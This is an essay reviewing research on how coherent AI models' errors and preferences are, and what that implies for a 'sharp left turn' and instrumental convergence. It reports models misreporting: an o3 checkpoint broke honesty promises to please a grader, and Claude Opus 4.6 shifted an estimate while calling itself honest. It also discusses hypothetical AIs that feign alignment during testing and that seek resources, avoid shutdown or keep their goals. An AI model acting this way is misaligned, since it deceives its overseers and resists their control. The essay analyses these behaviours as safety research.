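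Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers put ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three attempts with each, so the variance includes the effect of the prompt as well as chance. To check that 30 attempts were enough, they took 100 attempts at each GPQA question with o3-mini and found that the overall estimates stabilised after about 30.

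### Longer reasoning

The most consistent result, from Hägele and colleagues, is that error-incoherence was higher for groups of questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions a model took. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

This doesn't follow just from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, though one commenter thought it was trivial because mistakes are a source of variance. On a single pass-or-fail test, making more mistakes lowers error-incoherence, as the example above shows. Over many tests, error-incoherence rises only if a larger share of the failures comes from tests the model sometimes passes, rather than tests it never passes.

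Difficulty could still explain the result indirectly, since models usually reason longer about harder questions. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with longer than median reasoning from the rest. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer-reasoning group.

A critic suggested that the correlation between longer reasoning and more erratic answers may come from the questions, because short arguments may be able to support fewer of the possible answers than long ones. For example, a physics question might have one tempting wrong answer that takes two lines of reasoning to reach, and two other wrong answers that take a page of faulty algebra. Short attempts will end at the tempting answer or the right one, while long attempts could end at any of the four. If this explanation is right, the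 correlation is not evidence that reasoning for longer makes a model erratic.

Another result suggests that length itself is not to blame. Companies let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may often mean the model got stuck, whereas a larger budget gives it more opportunity to find and correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues also suspect that error correction explains the effect of budgets, but they found no clear pattern when they counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning, which they treated as a sign of correction.

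The closest later test, though not a direct replication, seems to show the opposite result. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The weights were the same, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered each question eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two of its wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, would match.

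| Test, with the 32-billion-parameter model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 30% | 49% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 61% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 59% | 77% |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two model sizes. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes got different questions wrong. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. This left too few questions for one comparison, but the other nine gave the same result.

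The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, is right five times and gives the same wrong answer the other three. Althoubi's measure is 100%, because all the wrong answers match. But error-incoherence is about 63% by the pass-or-fail formula, because the model switches between right and wrong answers. Althoubi also compared reasoning turned on with reasoning turned off, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning. Althoubi mentions earlier work in which a model's answers became more varied when researchers forced it to continue past its natural stopping point. Some reasoning may therefore make errors more uniform, until excessive reasoning makes them more varied again.

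### Larger models

The hot mess hypothesis is about intelligence, so the results for model size are a more direct test of it. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easiest questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

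The share of error that comes from variance can rise while a model improves, because bias and variance shrink at different rates. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20 on hard questions. A larger model halves bias² to 0.10 but reduces variance by only a quarter, to 0.15. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.25, but the share from variance rises from 50% to 60%.

Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence when they reasoned for a similar length of time, and reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

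*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the paper's abstract emphasises these results selectively. According to the abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". But Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group, and the essay treats Qwen3's increases as probably noise. One of the researchers replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. More capable systems were clearly more incoherent in two of the three settings, the survey and an experiment with artificial optimisers, and only the language models gave mixed results.

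The reply doesn't help the hypothesis much, because the two favourable settings are the least like advanced AI. One consists of 11 people's opinions. In the other, the researchers trained very small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The models learned from 20,000 of the program's paths towards that point. The researchers then ran each model by itself for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

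As the models got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This would be encouraging if it held for AI in general, because a sharp left turn requires competence to generalise further than good objectives do.

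The LessWrong essay replies that a small model missed the target because it lacked ability, not because it was aiming at something else. A commenter thought this missed the main result, which is evidence, though perhaps weak, that models learn the right target before they become good optimisers. But the models had only one target to learn and saw thousands of correct demonstrations of reaching it. They could not have learned a wrong goal that fits the training data as well as the right one, so the experiment can't show how often that happens. The models also always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

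In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. They asked nine older Qwen and Llama models science and trivia questions, and called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further attempts. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern on easy questions.

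But a consistent error doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. A model that always gives the wrong date for a battle may have learned the wrong date. A large Llama model consistently made the same errors as one Qwen model on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors might come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced later in training, but they didn't test either explanation.

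We can also ask whether capable models are becoming more consistent overall, rather than what share of their remaining error is inconsistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models give more stable answers when someone rephrases a question, and that reasoning helps too, although considerable instability remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two sets of tasks in which an AI acts as an agent. One of their measures gives a model the following score on a task that it completes with probability p:

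consistency = (2p − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues used a measure of consistency on which a model scores 0 if it succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. They combined this with other measures, such as how well a model handles faults in its tools and how accurately it estimates its chance of success. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. Their results support Hägele and colleagues' more cautious conclusion, that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate inconsistency, but not the stronger claim that greater intelligence makes agents less coherent.

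### Averaging several attempts

Averaging can remove inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, then averaged the probabilities it gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging E answers reduced the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged.

For example, suppose a model has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so 80% of its error comes from variance. If it averages 16 answers, the variance falls to 0.01 and the total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, of which only 20% is variance. The model's errors are now mostly consistent, even though its weights and any goals it might have are unchanged.

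Averaging over repeated attempts is often impractical for an AI that acts in the world, because it can't undo an action like deleting a database and try again. The researchers argue that variance will accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. But an AI can still compare many plans before it acts and check its work as it goes. The researchers expect other methods of error correction to reduce error-incoherence too. A highly capable AI would probably be good at such methods and have a strong reason to use them, whatever its goals.

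### Why error-incoherence is not incoherent preference

The LessWrong essay mainly objects that the researchers defined "incoherence" in one sense and then drew conclusions about another. For strict expected utility maximisation, the relevant sense of "coherence" is whether an agent's preferences fit a single utility function. Error-incoherence can be high in an agent whose preferences fit one and zero in an agent whose preferences don't.

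An AI with a perfectly consistent utility function may make random arithmetic slips on long problems, so most of its error could be variance. Conversely, an agent that uses Buchak's formula for weighing risks, with the numbers in the earlier example, makes both of Allais's choices every time, but no utility function over amounts of money fits those choices.

Inconsistency between attempts can also be useful. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, and a commenter pointed out that an ideal player would look highly incoherent by this measure. The same commenter wants a language model to give varied responses when using it for creative writing.

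One of the researchers accepted the criticism of the name and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The same researcher listed two other kinds of coherence that the team hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The second kind matters for long tasks, because a model might pursue a different wrong goal on each attempt but stick to it throughout that attempt. Its errors would look inconsistent across attempts, but it could still do organised harm in any one of them.

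Hägele and colleagues then revised *The Hot Mess of AI*, replacing "incoherence", the word used in the conference listing's abstract, with "error-incoherence". They also conceded that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. In the revised post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding. They also acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals.

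The researchers kept another argument for expecting incoherence. They describe language models as dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes step by step according to some rule. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal, so they argue that nobody should expect an AI to do so without considerable effort. The LessWrong essay replies that only a tiny fraction produce grammatical English too, yet language models do that very well because developers train them to.

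One of the researchers agreed about English and said it illustrated the point that developers have to work hard for every useful property. Critics responded that developers are working hard on this one by training AI to complete long tasks. The researcher replied that developers are trying to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. That seems right, but it weakens the argument from dynamical systems, because if training greatly reduces both kinds of error, the AI becomes an effective optimiser whichever kind makes up most of the remainder.

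### What the results imply for a sharp left turn

A commenter on the LessWrong essay related the measurements to the sharp left turn by comparing the errors each side of the debate should expect. If an AI's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, it will competently pursue the wrong objective in unfamiliar situations. Its failures should then be consistent, because it can work out which actions serve that objective and has little reason to choose at random. An AI that picked a new objective every day would keep undoing its own work, which is hard to reconcile with great competence. If capabilities don't generalise further than alignment, more of an AI's failures should come from ordinary confusion and could vary with irrelevant details.

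By this argument, finding mostly inconsistent errors in powerful models is evidence against a sharp left turn. The commenter wasn't sure how strong that evidence is, and thought the study gives only a very slight reason to expect far more capable systems to be confused rather than scheming.

The evidence is weak partly because a sharp left turn happens after alignment has appeared to work. Suppose an AI with a hidden goal cooperates during testing, passes each test 98% of the time, and fails only by mistake. By the pass-or-fail formula, its error-incoherence is 98%, whatever its hidden goal is. One of the researchers argued that a scheming AI fits their framework because it would consistently produce an outcome people don't want, and so would have high bias. This is true once the AI acts on its goal, but as the essay's author replied, it could look incoherent but friendly until then.

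The essay also asks why anyone should feel reassured by an AI whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. The researcher replied that this would be much better than the reverse, because any goal the AI hadn't been trained to pursue would differ between copies and over time. Copies with different goals would find it harder to cooperate against people, but the reply assumes that small errors on test questions are evidence of the AI's goals. A model can answer almost every chemistry question correctly and make random errors on the rest, whatever its goals are.

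The researcher expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because progress in AI has relied on scaling laws. These are regular relationships between a model's size or training and its error, and they have often held from toy systems up to intelligent models. But scaling laws describe a quantity that falls steadily as models grow, while error-incoherence rises with size on some questions and falls on others, so it is unclear which trend to extend. Soares also predicts a break with earlier behaviour, and a smooth trend among models that haven't gone through a sharp left turn can't rule one out.

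Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent errors would come to dominate in more capable models where developers reward the wrong thing. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. Greater capability should shrink the first gap and the variance, but not the second gap. They believe the second gap was negligible in their own tasks, where the reward was for correct answers and working code.

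The experiment on OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues suggests how this could happen. An early checkpoint broke a promise of honesty in 40% of runs where doing so seemed likely to please the grader, and a late checkpoint broke it in 87%. If we count dishonesty as the error and treat the runs as repeated attempts at one task, error-incoherence falls from 60% to 13% between the two checkpoints. The late checkpoint failed more often and more consistently because further training had made it better at pursuing something other than honesty.

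## Whether language models have preferences that fit a utility function

Error-incoherence describes a model's mistakes rather than its preferences. Researchers can test preferences more directly by offering a model many choices between outcomes and checking whether one ranking explains its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* and concluded that preferences become more coherent as models get larger.

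### Fitting a utility function to choices

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each prompt, they presented two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order.

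The researchers then fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, so when two outcomes have the same average utility, the model picks each half the time. Φ(1) is about 84%.

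We can work through a small example by hand if we set the denominator to 1 for every pair. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a mug in 15 of 20 answers, a horse over the kayak in 15 of 20, and the horse over the mug in 17 of 20. The inverse of Φ converts each rate into a gap in utility.

| Choice | Observed rate | Implied gap | Fitted gap | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak over mug | 75% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 72% |
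| Horse over kayak | 75% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 72% |
| Horse over mug | 85% | 1.04 | 1.14 | 87% |

The first two gaps add up to 1.34, but the third is only 1.04. A simple way to reconcile them is to spread the 0.30 mismatch evenly, taking 0.10 from each of the first two gaps and adding 0.10 to the third. The mug then has a utility of 0, the kayak 0.57 and the horse 1.14, which imply rates close to all three.

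If the model picks the mug over the horse 75% of the time, its preferences form a cycle. The same method then gives all three outcomes a utility of 0 and predicts a 50% rate for every choice. A utility function can't fit circular preferences, so they show up as a poor fit.

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked the model to choose between the outcomes in 8,965 of them, then used its answers to fit an average utility and a spread for each outcome, or 1,000 numbers in total. They then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices in other pairs.

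### Results for more capable models

The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with a program that answers at random. The last column shows how each measure varied with models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% | 0.87 |
| Choices that the fitted utilities predict | 92.0% | 50.3% | 0.76 |
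| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | 2.5% | 33% | −0.79 (on a log scale) |

Confidence is the share of a model's answers that pick the more frequently chosen of two outcomes. Random answers score above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues report that preference cycles occur less than 1% of the time in the largest models.

Rising confidence in a model's choices is only weak evidence that its preferences are complete. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it is unable to compare the two. An agent with complete preferences can also be indifferent between the options, and would then have low confidence.

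To test expected utility, the researchers included gambles among the outcomes. Suppose the fitted utility of receiving $100 is 0.8 and that of receiving nothing is −0.4. A 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0.2. If the model's choices imply a utility of 0.3 for the gamble, the error is 0.1. The average error was lower in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was −0.68 when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the weighted average for the individual candidates.

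This result bears more directly on strict maximisation than any other in *Utility Engineering*, but a small average error can hide a systematic pattern like the Allais choices. The comparison is also indirect, because an outcome's utility is estimated from how often the model picks it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern would derive it from gambles.

Another result is evidence against strict maximisation. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, the kind of discounting that makes Miller and Yampolskiy's agent reverse its plans. Hyperbolic curves fitted more capable models better (the correlation between MMLU score and the remaining error was −0.58). The fit of exponential curves, which don't produce such reversals, did not improve with capability. Greater capability may therefore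 make a model's choices over time more regular without making them fit a fixed utility function. The experiment couldn't test whether a model would reverse its choice as the payments drew nearer, because the $1,000 was always available immediately.

Larger models might also be coherent because they have learned what people generally consider better. Almost everyone would rather receive $500,000 than $10, and a model that had learned thousands of such judgements could rank outcomes consistently without having any preference among them. Larger models also have utilities that are more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because their training data overlap. They could predict a large model's utilities from its internal activity nearly as well as from its choices. This shows that the model contains information about these utilities, but the result would be the same if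 that information were only about what people value.

### Wording, order and forced choice

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from fitted utilities that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result depended on the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries from that study, in both orders, three times each. It ranked some countries' lives above others on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, but when a five-point scale offered "No preference" as the midpoint, it chose that option in 100% of comparisons.

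They also tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a full answer instead of a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average response by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys.

In another test, the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters. The letters in each pair had the same content but differed in cultural tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. The test covered six such contrasts, with 100 pairs for each.

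| Change to the question | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Contrasts with a clear effect (p < 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the letters together or separately | 0.025 | 0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Using a scale of four, five or six points | 0.031 | 0.088 | 4 of 6 |
| Playing a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating or not | 0.015 | 0.770 | 3 of 6 |

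(The effects are weighted differences between average ratings or, where there were three versions, the spread of the averages.)

Asking for reasons had the largest effect, but it is the least troubling, because writing an explanation may bring in a relevant consideration that would otherwise be left out. A preference that depends on the number of points on the scale is harder to justify, though that effect was small.

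More recent models are also sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure rather than practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, which could be sensible because the shopper has revealed what they want. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised it by 36%. That is better evidence of inconsistency, because the money usually buys the same things either way.

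The later version of *Utility Engineering* defends forced choice, though it doesn't respond to Khan and colleagues' experiment. Mazeika and colleagues accept that even leading models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for, but they argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to answer. For instance, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% rate for each outcome, and this made utility functions fit much better across many models. They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes similarly when the questions were in any of seven languages, contained typing errors, or used labels other than A and B.

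This is a reasonable explanation of the order effects, but the car may not be a case of indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in either order. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000, its preferences would have a gap, like those of the collector with the egg and the wedding album. The reported sums are too far apart to distinguish indifference from a gap.

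The reply also doesn't explain Khan and colleagues' result. If GPT-4o were indifferent between the lives of people from different countries, its forced choices, averaged over both orders of the options, should have split evenly, but they didn't. Perhaps it has a weak preference that its training discourages it from stating. It still treats the lives as equal under one format and unequal under another, so no single utility function over lives saved fits both sets of answers. A utility function could fit both if it also gave weight to not expressing such a preference, but nobody has tested this.

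*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about an experiment on seven models newer than GPT-4o, reports that they too rate people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe when forced to choose.

### Long contexts and personas

Mazeika and colleagues also asked their questions after showing the models long records of software engineering work. GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's rankings hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes barely drifted as the researchers revealed the record in ten stages. But these records were unrelated to the choices. A long conversation in which someone argues with the model, or hours of work towards a goal, would be a harder test.

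Personas make a much larger difference. The researchers told a model that it was a politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. A single set of weights can therefore produce many different rankings, each of which may be consistent.

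This doesn't prove that the model's own preferences changed, since an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't acquire Macbeth's ambitions. But the default assistant may also be a role. If it is, a utility function that fits the model's choices well describes the assistant's preferences, and the model could act on different ones whenever its context leads it to play another role.

### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

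Mazeika and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether models' rankings match their freer decisions. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and checked whether it named the painting it had assigned the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The match is far from perfect, and the models only stated a choice without acting on it.

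Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four areas: countries, religions, animal species and government policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a specified outcome, such as saving people of a particular nationality. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

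| First version of the prompt | Second version | Pairs in which the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% in the first row is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. A direct appeal for effort did improve the models' work, so they were capable of better work.

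Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. Their result is good evidence for these tasks, but there are other explanations. A model may doubt that the sponsor exists. It may also prefer to write as well as the user asks, whoever benefits. That preference is about how the model acts, and a perfectly coherent agent could have it. The models' work was worse when the outcome was harmful, which shows that consequences can affect it, though safety training might be responsible. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost.

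Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had found a similar split in an earlier study of five leading models, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They measured the models' preferences between entities and compared these with the models' later behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

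In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on a certain side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that benefited the good cause, and the effects were stronger in newer models. In one case, the estimate had to be below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, kept lowering the number of spots per giraffe while repeatedly writing that it was being honest, and settled on 36 million.

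Betley and colleagues also asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and, in separate conversations, to choose between two of them at random on a user's behalf. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was about 0.8. This fell to about 0.1, indistinguishable from zero, when GPT-5.5 had a tool for flipping a coin. For Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation without tools was 0.46. Some of the bias may reflect concern for the user, since ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted the choices almost as well for GPT-5.5 and slightly better for Claude Opus 4.8.

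These results don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's. Changing an estimate from 41 million to 36 million is enough to send the money to the good cause, while writing a better essay only improves a model's chance of winning a competition. Preferences may affect behaviour mainly when the answer leads directly to the outcome and the model has some freedom in what to answer. In an exploratory experiment with AI agents, Betley and colleagues did find that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. They don't claim that models pursue these values outside the tests, and many of the biases were small.

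The weight a model gives to different goals can also change between settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard one-off choices with their play in strategic games. The one-off choices implied considerably more concern for the partner's payoff than the games did, and every model's weight on the environment was high in the choices and substantially lower in the games. An agent might have a reason to act differently when a partner can respond, but the study fits the payoffs in both settings. The difference therefore looks more like a change in the trade-off itself, which is what we would expect from a partly coherent agent.

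### What a good fit leaves open

A good fit is evidence that a model's choices between the tested outcomes are mostly transitive, at least after averaging over the order of the options. The result isn't trivial in the way that Shah's utility function for the twitching robot is, because the researchers chose the outcomes beforehand and random answers fail the test.

Strict maximisation requires much more. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o mispredicted 8% of its choices. Some of those may have been near-ties or slips, and others real conflicts, but the overall percentage doesn't distinguish them. Forcing the model to choose also hides any gaps in its preferences, and a good fit to choices between certain outcomes doesn't test the independence axiom, which concerns gambles. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a utility function can represent absolute moral constraints only awkwardly, with infinite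 values. Their list of outcomes also largely omits the AI's own behaviour, such as whether it keeps a promise to its user.

Even perfectly consistent rankings wouldn't show that a model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest, just as a restaurant critic's ranking of dishes doesn't show that the critic wants to cook them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore recommends using tests of this kind as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

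The fitted utility function could also describe the wrong preferences. An AI with a hidden goal would have a reason to answer as its developers hoped, and a capable one could do so consistently. Researchers would then recover a utility function for its feigned preferences. This matters more for a system near a sharp left turn than for GPT-4o, which gave awkward answers about the value of different nationalities' lives that a careful deceiver would be unlikely to give.

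Experiments could test whether an AI agent acts on its stated preferences by giving it a limited budget of money or computing time to divide among real tasks. Researchers could vary the order of the tasks, add gambles, offer small bonuses to look for gaps in its preferences, and start many copies from the same state. If the agent's spending kept following its stated ranking over weeks of work, that would be much stronger evidence of a single utility function than thousands more answers to questions with two options.

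## What partial coherence changes about the danger

Partial coherence after a sharp left turn would make people safer only if the case for catastrophe relies on strict maximisation. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes that case on behalf of MIRI, arguing that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, that superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented and to have the wrong goals, and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. None of these claims mentions a utility function.

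Arguments that an AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. For instance, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and to stop anyone from switching them off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these means also includes improving technology, thinking better and keeping one's present goals.

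### Where the argument needs a utility function

The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The AI has preferences about what happens in the world.
2. Resources and continued operation would help it to satisfy them.
3. It therefore tries to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
4. It is capable enough to succeed, and people lose control.

A partly coherent agent can easily have preferences that resources would help to satisfy. Someone who can't decide between becoming a farmer and becoming a sculptor could still use £1 million. Whether the AI would succeed in getting resources depends mainly on how capable it is.

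The assumption that an AI has a utility function matters most when we infer that it will try to seize power. A strict maximiser compares seizing power with every alternative on a single scale, and seizes power whenever that has the highest expected utility. A partly coherent agent may want more computers while planning a project but not while talking to its operators, or it may have no exchange rate between gaining computers and breaking a promise. We therefore can't infer whether such an agent will seek power.

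*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that instrumental convergence depends on what happens inside the AI, not just on the set of possible plans. Which plan an AI picks depends on how it computes its next action, including its goals and any rules of thumb it uses. The essay distinguishes instrumental convergence from "success-conditioned convergence", the claim that most plans that achieve something very hard, such as a major scientific advance, are dangerous. If that claim is true, it applies to any AI that achieves such things, including a partly coherent one. The essay doesn't argue that very powerful AI would be safe.

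*Against Instrumental Convergence* accepts that maximisers of simple utility functions would seek resources and protect themselves, but argues that most possible minds are not maximisers in the usual sense. That may be true, but developers don't pick minds at random. They train AIs to complete difficult tasks, and the minds that can do so may be very unusual.

### An agent with random desires

Even a strict maximiser might not seek power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and asks what we can predict about its choices using standard expected utility theory.

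Gallow first distinguishes the claim that having power would be useful to Sia from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. People often confuse the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop new technology would only delay the delivery.

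Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about Sia's desires. His answer is less convincing for an AI with a very long project, because such an AI could spend a year acquiring resources and still have nearly all its time left.

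To make "most goals" precise, Gallow gives every possible history of the world a random score for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. He assumes that every history has the same expected score, that a score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and that the scores are independent of each other. If Sia picks a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, it is as likely to prefer the first of any two plans as the second.

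Gallow still finds that Sia is more likely than chance to choose options that leave less to luck, keep its desires unchanged, and give it more choices later. "More likely than chance" is a weak standard, since with ten options it means a probability above 10%. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* more directly disputes goal preservation, one of Bostrom's items, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

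A critic replied that the important question is what Sia will do first, and that comparing complete plans in pairs does not address it. Suppose Sia can leave things as they are, which keeps 10 possible futures open, or build a factory, which opens 90 others. If its desires are random and it knows where each plan leads, each of the 100 futures is equally likely to be its favourite. There is then a 90% chance that Sia's favourite future requires the factory, even though any particular future with a factory has only an even chance of beating any particular future without one.

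Gallow's bias towards having more choices applies to this example, but he warns that having more choices isn't the same as being safe or powerful. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If the game allows up to nine rounds, there are ten plans, and nine begin with Russian roulette. If Sia is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it has a 90% chance of risking its life.

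The example is odd because Sia gets more choices by risking death, whereas staying alive usually keeps more choices open. The critic described a more realistic environment, where an agent could improve its technology early and use it for a million steps. Gallow acknowledged that he didn't know which of the biases he described would have the stronger effect there.

Other commenters objected to treating an agent's goals as random. One would expect an agent to value similar histories similarly, so knowing its score for one history should help us predict its scores for others. Another thought that the only meaningful distribution over goals is the one training produces, which could be better or worse for people than a random one. This last objection seems to me a fair criticism of both sides, since neither Bostrom's argument nor Gallow's uses much information about training.

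Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises instrumental convergence more broadly, arguing that its definition has been so murky that it may never have produced a meaningful prediction about the real world. Even on the most charitable reading, Arepo thinks it predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. Arepo also places it among the sweeping predictions people make before they have evidence, which have a poor record, and warns that takeover scenarios based on it could encourage warlike and nationalistic attitudes.

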